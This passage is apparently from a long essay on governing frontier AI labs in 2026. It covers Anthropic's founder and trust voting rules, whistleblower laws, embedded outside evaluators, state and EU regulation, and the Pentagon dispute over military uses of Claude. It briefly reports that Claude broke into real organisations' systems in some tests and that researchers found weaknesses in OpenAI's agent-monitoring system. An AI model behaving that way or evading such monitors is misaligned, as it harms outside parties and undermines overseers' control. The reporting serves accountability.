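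### When the trust wants a new chief executive

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei itself and can only change directors in the hope that they will. Four of the seven directors would have to vote to dismiss him.

Suppose the trust fills its three seats with people who want him out, and the three directors chosen by the general vote support him. The outcome depends on the seventh seat:

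| The seventh director | Vote to dismiss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the trust | 4–3 | Amodei goes |
| Agrees with the founders | 3–4 | Amodei stays |
| Seat is vacant | 3–3 | The motion fails and Amodei stays |

If the seventh director supports Amodei, the trust can't remove that director without the committee's consent. If the seat is vacant, the founders only need the committee to keep it vacant by rejecting the trust's nominees. The trust wins if an independent-minded director already holds the seat when the dispute begins, because removing that person also requires the committee's consent.

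This count assumes that everyone votes. Amodei and his sister might have to abstain from a vote on his job because of their conflict of interest, though the founders' lawyers would contest this. If they did abstain, the trust's three directors would outnumber the one remaining director.

Jesse Fried told The Irish Times (*After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026) that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. That seems fair for routine business, but it is too mild for a fight over the chief executive, in which the trust would need a fourth dependable director it doesn't have. Israel's 2023 assurance to investors now looks stronger than ever, which should worry anyone relying on the trust to remove a bad leader at Anthropic.

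Amodei's co-founders are a greater threat to him. Four of them could elect new directors to the three seats filled by the general vote. Those directors and the trust's three would together hold six of the seven votes.

### When the founders and employees want to change the trust

Thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Overruling the trust is presumably the main use of Class E stock, since its holders vote on only a few matters and get no money from it.

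Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 employees hold equal Class E votes and a simple majority of them is enough. Four founders and 2,501 employees could then beat the five trustees, even if every outside investor sided with the trust. A higher threshold would require more employees, but they might still meet it. At OpenAI, about 91% of the staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

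Anthropic's employees own shares and might side with a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, so their vote is a weak defence for the trust in the kind of crisis where it would matter most. But employees who joined because of the company's safety promises might refuse to weaken the trust if the founders wanted to weaken it for money. Requiring the founders to persuade thousands of people, in a discussion that would be hard to keep private, is better than letting four of them decide alone.

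The listing made the trust safer from investors but more exposed to the founders it is supposed to oversee. Before the listing, Fried and his co-author Reiter warned that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Outside shareholders now hold less than half of the general vote, so they can't form any majority without the founders.

### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date but disappears once most of the founders have gone. KSL explains that shareholders will then elect directors in three groups for three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace them all at one meeting. Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic then, although he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

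The trust may therefore matter most after 2030 or 2040, when nobody at Anthropic remembers why it began. But the most dangerous decisions might come much sooner, while seven people who agree about most things still hold the general vote. If someone with no interest in the mission acquired the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, though outsiders would have trouble enforcing them.

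### Meta and Alphabet

Founder control is common in large technology companies. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of the stock, mostly in shares with ten votes each. If a founder holds a fraction f of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder's part of the vote is

v = 10f / (1 + 9f)

At 13%, that gives about 60%. The founder needs just over one-eleventh of the stock, about 9%, to keep a majority.

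Anthropic's fixed share doesn't have this limit. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they held their 14% in ten-vote shares, they would start with about 62% of the vote and drop to 22% after giving away 80% of the stock. The Class F share leaves them with 50.1% whatever they give away or sell, and new stock can't dilute it, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported. This makes the pledge easier to keep, since the founders can give away stock without losing control. It also means they could keep control long after they no longer have a large financial stake in the company.

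Meta is the best reason to worry about founder control. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who raised the subject at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Some of Meta's investors were asking for more caution and couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, whereas the usual argument for founder control assumes that investors want profit and the founder wants something better. Nobody can show that their proposals would have prevented the harm, but an ordinary voting structure would at least have given Zuckerberg a reason to take them seriously.

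Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of Alphabet's votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. In 2014 Google created a non-voting class so that it could issue stock without reducing their voting power. Their control protected Google's leaders from a shareholder revolt both when they stopped censoring Chinese search results in 2010 and when they dropped the pledge on AI weapons in 2025.

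Anthropic's investors have accepted a similar risk. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, told The Irish Times that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves." If Anthropic resumed training in January before finishing its security work, investors who feared a theft or a catastrophic accident could complain, but they would have no better chance of replacing directors than investors who thought the delay was too long. Only the trust might be able to stop the founders, and it would need that seventh director to do so.

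Few investors seem to have made governance a condition of buying. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and The Irish Times reports that few of their questions were about governance. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a senior partner at 1789 Capital, said of the shares, "You have to own it," although his firm had dropped a planned investment during the Pentagon dispute.

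Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds the New York Times as an older model. Its controlling family elects about 70% of the directors through a separate class of stock, while public shareholders elect the rest. The family has kept the paper independent of outside buyers for generations. But the developer of a dangerous model may not be able to correct a mistake the next day, as a newspaper's owners usually can.

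### DeepMind asks for independence too late

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI lab, sought protection after they had sold their voting shares. Google bought the lab in 2014, reportedly after promising to keep its technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. The founders then negotiated for years for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like that of a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

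DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Alphabet owned all of the lab and paid for its research. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet forgave it a debt of £1.1 billion the same year. Demis Hassabis and his colleagues could argue or resign, but they could not outvote Alphabet. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, which gave him more influence inside the company but did not make him independent of it.

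The promise Demis Hassabis obtained when he sold DeepMind to Google wouldn't have let him overrule the company if he had opposed the withdrawal of its weapons pledge in 2025, which he instead defended. Anthropic's founders put their voting rights in place before the public could buy shares. The Legal 500 also concludes that founders should secure control before listing, citing Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders are in court because they sought extra control seven years after it listed.

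However, a legally independent DeepMind would still have needed billions of pounds for computing, and Google was the most likely source.

### Pressure that needs no votes

Anthropic has the same weakness. Its Class N stock belongs mainly to strategic partners, some of which presumably also supply its chips or computing power. These partners have almost no votes, but a supplier doesn't need votes to refuse a discount or serve a rival first. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 but still helped defeat the directors. Anthropic also has to pay its computing bills regardless of who elects its board.

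A government can act against a company whatever its share structure. The Pentagon's designation applied to Anthropic as a company, and the trust had no power to lift it. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act in February, the order would have bound the company's directors whether or not the trust had chosen them. The trustees could have appointed directors more willing to resist, but those directors would still have been subject to the same courts.

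Founder control helps when a government pressures a company through its investors. If a blacklisting halves the share price, shareholders who want to give in can't elect a board that will. This protection is untested, because Anthropic didn't have the Class F share when it refused the Pentagon. Founder control also makes the company easier to pressure for an official who is willing to threaten individuals. The official might have to frighten thousands of shareholders at a company with scattered ownership, but at Anthropic four people, named in the prospectus, are enough to win the general vote.

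## Can staff, outside evaluators and the law support a leader who refuses?

Founders who control the votes can refuse a demand without fearing their shareholders. But voting control doesn't show them what their own models are doing or place the same burdens on rivals. Employees and outside evaluators can help with the first problem, and laws that bind every lab can help with the second. Employees, evaluators and laws can also make it harder for a leader to give in quietly.

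### What employees risk by speaking

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms, Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. But an employee with most of her savings in a company's shares will probably stay quiet even if it has never carried out such a threat.

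That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the labs to drop such agreements and give staff an anonymous way to warn directors and regulators. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. A frontier developer may not punish an employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished her anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the reports it receives to their directors every quarter. With a similar rule at NASA, the Thiokol engineers'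 warning might have reached people above the managers who kept it to themselves, but a quarterly report would have come too late because the launch was the next morning.

The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a salesperson or contractor who discovers a danger may have to rely on older laws. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who learned that her company had secretly agreed to let an agency use its model for mass surveillance would probably fall outside the law. Reports can stay confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often employees have used the law.

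In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would cover contractors as well as employees and stop companies from making them waive their rights. It had not passed either chamber by the end of that year.

### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stage of model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he said the labs were "gambling with our lives." NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads a team that tests whether the company's alignment methods hold up. He said the company didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

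Amodei published his call to slow the industry a few days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have influenced him, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause, because he gave other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face, and could hardly have worked out a three-step plan in a few days.

When an employee resigns in protest, the company loses a skilled worker and the public gets a credible warning, but the company also loses an objector. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would oppose a reckless launch. If 20 of them resign first, opposition falls from 30% to about 13%, or 10 of the remaining 80. A threat by many employees to resign together, like the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023, is more powerful than resigning. That threat helped a chief executive against his board, so employees' power supports a leader's refusal only when most of them agree with it.

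### Putting outsiders in the building

An outside evaluator can object without giving up a career at the lab. Evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates of the attack support the argument.

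Anthropic carried out its September promise first. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had office space, company hardware and broad access to its systems (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, but Anthropic became more flexible during the talks (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

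OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts |
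| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions; no veto | Redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Power to stop work | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Altman had promised employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable, though Transluce expects broader access in 2027. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

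Apollo's terms also limit what it can learn from a worried employee. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about her manager would have good reason to stay away. Even when an approved employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

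In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had limited the evaluation to one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the offer. According to Chen, the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and could talk to staff and ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

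OpenAI has good reason to be cautious, since a foreign intelligence service could recruit anyone with access to source code and unreleased models. But OpenAI chooses the evaluators, approves their staff and decides how much they see, which is a lot of control for a company under examination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the programme didn't fulfil Altman's pledge, and the programme's terms support both judgements.

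### What a report can change

Evaluators with no power to stop a lab can still influence it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR then updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its argument along similar lines. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They had found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI's engineers could fix without anyone ordering them to.

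Reports are less useful when a company doesn't want to hear the findings. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three parts: somebody can see what a company does, can make it explain itself, and can impose consequences. Embedded evaluators provide much of the visibility and some of the power to demand explanations, but consequences depend on whoever reads their reports.

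Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation and can take disputes there directly. Transluce can't halt a release, but the committee can, and Transluce doesn't need Altman's permission to show it evidence. This access seems more valuable than the public report, which can't include results on models that OpenAI hasn't released.

Evaluators also have limited time. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A team that stays for months can do better but will still depend on the company's employees to tell it where to look.

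A chief executive who wants to delay a model can cite an evaluator's warning to investors who think he is being timid. If he wants to release the model despite the warning, he has to explain why, at least to his directors. Evaluators would have been less useful to Amodei in February 2026, because no test could have settled his dispute with the Pentagon over who should decide how the military uses Claude.

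### Laws with and without a stop

Legislators have mostly required companies to publish information. Officials in Europe can do more:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Fine up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
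| EU AI Act | Suppliers of general-purpose models in the EU | Test a model, order its withdrawal, fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord | The companies that signed it | Nothing enforceable |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines for breaking the framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Fining a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less, for example by writing only that it "may consider" a pause, which is hard to violate.

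New York's law also relies on published safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside audits. An audit requirement is more useful than publication alone, because an auditor can compare what a company promised with what it did. But an auditor whom the company selects and pays may not want to lose the client.

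The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand changes to a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, or order a company to withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $1.3 billion if revenue continued at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026. By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and it can't stop a lab from training a model in California or selling it to the Pentagon.

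States can also sue under more general laws. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety. These are allegations, and a suit comes after the harm, but an executive who argues for caution can now tell colleagues that moving too fast may lead to a lawsuit.

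### How a duty on everyone helps a willing leader

A binding rule removes the best argument against refusing, which is that a rival will go ahead. Take the assurance game again, with the same scores as before, and suppose a law now fines any lab that continues. If the fine costs f points and p is the probability that the rival pauses, the lab should pause when

4p > (3 − f)p + (2 − f)(1 − p), which means p > (2 − f)/3

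With a fine of 1 point, the lab needs to be only one-third confident that its rival will pause, rather than two-thirds. The rival faces the same fine, so it is also more likely to pause. If the fine is above 2 points, the lab should pause whatever it expects the rival to do.

Some labs would rather exploit a rival's pause than join it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With that game's scores, a fine of 1 point would never persuade such a lab to pause. A modest penalty can therefore be enough for leaders who already want to stop, but the others need a severe one.

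None of the American laws in the table sets a level of danger at which every lab must stop. SB 53 lets each company set its own limits, so a careful lab can still lose business to a rival with weaker ones. The laws do place similar requirements on all large developers to publish plans and report incidents, which at least stops any of them from gaining an advantage through secrecy.

They also help much more against commercial pressure than against state pressure. An executive can tell a customer that the law forbids a sale, but she can't say that to a government that is demanding something lawful. Reporting the pressure to a federal authority may not help if federal officials are applying it.

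### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety agreement. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

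OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so the accord has had at least some effect. Mowshowitz was troubled that OpenAI cited it without mentioning Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. A voluntary agreement can bring careless companies up to a minimum standard, but it can also give a company that promised more an excuse to do only the minimum.

It would give little support to a leader who refused the government. Seven months before the signing, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a company can't rely on a promise of self-policing if he does something similar again.

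### Who can say no?

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a way to close the gap between being able to inspect a lab's work and being able to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping still makes a difference. Rosenbacke and colleagues make three proposals and ask every lab three questions: who inside the company can say no, who outside it can check, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it.

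First, every important decision should have a named owner. Before anyone acted on a decision, the company would record the evidence, who challenged it, who made it and whether it could be undone. The public would see a summary without the challengers' names, so a junior engineer could object without suffering for it. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date. A decision record like this would have made it harder for NASA and Thiokol each to treat the Challenger launch as the other's decision.

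Second, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each lab a supervisor, modeled on bank supervision, with authority to stop it from starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The labs would pay into a common fund so that none of them paid its own supervisor, and the chief executive couldn't dismiss the supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that this authority is useless if nobody exercises it. Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used their strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

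The supervisor could only say no, so a customer who wanted a limit dropped would need both the chief executive and the supervisor to give way. If each would give way 40% of the time, independently of the other, both would do so only 16% of the time. But the list of actions covers training, release and agents, not contracts, so a supervisor with exactly these powers could not have stopped Anthropic from accepting the Pentagon's clause.

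Third, each lab should publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every four months, and one team needs six months to review each. After a year, the team has reviewed only one of the lab's three new models. The lab would also have to say in advance which checks must be complete before it takes the next step. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that checking quickly doesn't prove a model is safe. A lab could also shorten the review by asking easier questions.

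Under the proposal, labs would start with publication, which one company can do alone without slowing down. Giving outsiders the power to order a stop would require a contract that takes effect only once enough labs have signed, and eventually a law. This order makes the plan realistic, but the first step leaves leaders with almost all their power. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea.

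### Testing Anthropic's answers

A real answer to any of the three questions must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. Anthropic has published enough to attempt all three:

| Question | Name | Date | Number | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inside can say no? | Amodei, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | 24 February 2026 | Apparently no count of decisions challenged or changed | Used in November |
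| Who outside can check? | METR | 15 October 2026 | Six evaluators | None |
| What if building outpaces checking? | No separate owner | No clear start date | A trial wait of 14 days | Apparently untested |

Anthropic comes closest on the first question. Its policy sets out who decides, and it used its internal stop in November, when it delayed its next model. Anthropic has also reported that it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. But the test here is how often somebody challenged a decision and changed it, and these figures only count incidents. The delay doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic could have stopped the model if Amodei had wanted to go ahead.

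On the second question, METR can see a great deal and publish what it thinks, including its objections to redactions, but Anthropic has given it no authority to halt anything. On the third, a 14-day wait is a measurable promise, but the 14 days could pass before the evaluators finish. A stricter rule would delay the next step until they finish, and Amodei could adopt one without waiting for a rival or a law.

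## Should a company executive be the one to draw the line?

An executive can be able to refuse a government without having legitimate authority over the decision. If Amodei ordered a longer wait before using a new model, the order would bind only Anthropic, so few people would question his right to give it. But his two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude restricted what an army could do, and even some people who agree with the limits think he had no right to set them.

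Writers on the dispute mostly defend one of three views. Some think elected governments and their officers should decide on every lawful military and security use. Others think a company may decline to sell whatever it considers unsafe or wrong. A third group wants legislatures to set the limits, so that neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive decides alone.

### The case for elected officials

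In February, the Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations, and everyone else complies. A company that adds its own rules for the military is making policy without a mandate, which he called "not democratic," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He said he did want guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications." His argument has four premises:

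1. How a state uses force and watches its citizens is a public decision.
2. Public decisions belong to people whom voters can remove.
3. Voters can remove a president, and the defence secretary with him, but they can't remove Amodei.
4. A usage restriction gives the supplier part of a public decision.

O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company that markets itself as indispensable to the nation's future can't then decide when the nation may use its product to defend itself. She is the chief legal affairs officer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

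Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, argued that someone has to interpret even a simple ban. *Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson of Stratechery, quotes his example of an aircraft carrier parked off the coast of a country that considers the United States an aggressor. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether the carrier's guns are defensive, and the supplier will want a say.

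Some of Anthropic's sympathisers agree that a company executive should not be the one to draw the line. Harvard law student Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, supports both limits and calls the government's response "a brazen abuse of power." But Gantt says setting the limits was the job of voters and their representatives, however wise the company's leaders may be.

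Thompson's own argument starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson wrote, no government will let a private company control it independently, so Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or expect the state to destroy it or remove Amodei. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) replied that this may predict how powerful governments behave, but doesn't make the behaviour acceptable. He also thought the argument explained this case poorly, since a government that feared private control of AI would have acted against the whole industry.

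Michael's third premise is weaker than it looks, because voters can judge only what they know about and the military keeps much of its use of AI secret. Rost borrows a useful test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who held that nobody should have unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. The test is whether the people affected can challenge a decision. If an agency secretly buys and analyses an American's location records, that person can't challenge it, and a foreign civilian near an autonomous weapon has no vote in American elections. Amodei fails this test too, since the public can't remove him and Anthropic's investors barely can. His lack of a mandate is a good objection to his authority, but it doesn't prove that the officials' authority is adequate.

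### The case for a right to refuse

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors. The company said the two sides shouldn't work together if they couldn't agree on how to do so. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* similarly describes the dispute as a procurement disagreement, in which either side may walk away and neither is wrong simply for taking a position.

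The America First Policy Institute also accepts that a company may walk away, so the disagreement is narrower than the rhetoric suggests. It is about whether a supplier may stay in military systems on its own terms, and whether the government may punish it for insisting on them.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He objected to autonomous weapons because current models aren't reliable enough. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails, so this reason gives him some authority, at least until the models improve. He objected to mass surveillance because he considers it incompatible with democratic values. Knowing how to build Claude doesn't make him a better judge of that than anyone else, so here he can claim only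 a right not to take part.

Fourteen Catholic theologians and ethicists supported this right in a court brief. They said that clear boundaries are reasonable where technology can violate life, dignity and freedom, and that Anthropic's boundaries reflected "caution, not defiance," according to Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026).

Seventeen former security officials, including former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, were more concerned about the punishment. They argued in October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation," according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Someone could accept that argument and still think the Pentagon should write the rules for its own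 weapons.

Philosophers have mostly discussed conscience in individuals. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined conscientious refusal as disobeying a more or less direct legal order. By that definition Amodei's refusal was milder, because he turned down contract terms and broke no law. He would have faced such an order only if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act. Levison, who gave the FBI his encryption keys in illegible type, came closer to conscientious refusal.

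A chief executive's refusal also differs from a conscript's because many of the consequences fall on shareholders and staff who may disagree with him. His company may also be the only supplier, as Anthropic was in the Pentagon's classified systems. Medicine has a similar problem when the only doctor in a town won't perform a procedure. Many professional codes let doctors refuse if they say so in advance, refer the patient elsewhere and still help in an emergency. Amodei did well on the first two standards, since his limits were in writing before the 2025 contract and he offered to help the department change suppliers. Whether he met the third is disputed, given Michael's testimony about exceptions in real time.

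### Complicity when a rival will do the work

If another company will supply the same AI, an executive's refusal may seem to achieve nothing except keeping the executive from taking part. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. Someone who counts only consequences should tell George to accept. Williams objected that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for other people's.

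Christopher Kutz went further in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that people share responsibility for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. His examples include the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where no single crew's bombs changed the result much. On this view, xAI's willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms wouldn't excuse Anthropic for accepting them too.

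Kutz's principle applies less clearly to a company that sells a general-purpose model, because a supplier that doesn't know what a customer is planning isn't taking part in the plan. After Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued for months about surveillance and autonomous weapons, Amodei could hardly have claimed not to know that the model might be used for them. But the Pentagon denied wanting to use it for either, and supplying the model would not make Anthropic complicit in wrongs the Pentagon never committed.

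The consequences of refusing still matter. If the model that replaced Claude made more mistakes in choosing targets, civilians might die partly because Amodei refused to take part in something else. A leader who refuses for reasons of conscience should at least ask whether the replacement will be worse. Amodei's offer of a smooth handover reduced that risk but didn't remove it.

### The case for Congress

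Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objected that a defence secretary and a chief executive were settling the rules for military AI by haggling. He thought a company should be free to refuse and the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere, but that neither freedom gives the public a lasting rule, because only legislation would still apply after a change of supplier or president.

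Gantt adds that private limits may make legislation less likely. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, he argues, nobody would have protested and no legislator would have held a hearing. The timing partly supports him. The limits had been in Anthropic's terms since 2024 without leading to a statute, but Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill 18 days after the Pentagon's deadline. However, Congress had also passed no general limits on the military uses that Anthropic allowed, so a false sense of protection can't fully explain its inaction. A refusal that becomes public may even make legislation more likely by showing legislators what the law doesn't cover.

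Slotkin told Pentagon officials at a hearing that there was "really no law" on their use of AI, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. Michael had said the country already had "a robust set of laws about surveillance." Both have a point, because surveillance law is extensive but much of it predates AI.

Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act and the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would both bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied it:

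| | Anthropic's terms | AI Guardrails Act | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No domestic monitoring or targeting without an individual legal basis | Less specific than rival bills |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal attack without human involvement | No autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight and a waiver from the secretary | Allowed with "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a means of stopping the weapon |
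| Nuclear launch | Not among the two limits | No AI decision | No AI decision |
| Whom it binds | Users of Claude | The Defense Department | The Defense Department |

The details of Slotkin's bill come from *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) on congress.wiki, a site that summarises legislation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft, which would also require the military to record how weapons select targets and to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft assigns testing of the weapons to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

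Slotkin's office said in *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) that she had worked to include her act in the draft. The Arms Control Association attributes most of the text to a different bill, by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Either way, the Republican majority accepted the text, so limits on military AI have some support in both parties.

None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the committee approved its bill 18 to 9, but in July the Senate failed, 50 to 46, to advance it to debate. The House passed its own version 216 to 212. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules on human control of autonomous weapons, reports in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft had none. In mid-November, committee staff were still negotiating a compromise. If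 Congress doesn't pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so his language could well return.

Congress may also set looser limits than Amodei would like. The Senate committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Someone who wants Congress to decide has to accept that result, at least until the next election. But permission to use a weapon doesn't oblige any company to supply it, so Amodei could still decline. He would lose that choice only if Congress compelled companies to sell or barred suppliers from setting conditions.

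### A lawful use that proves abusive

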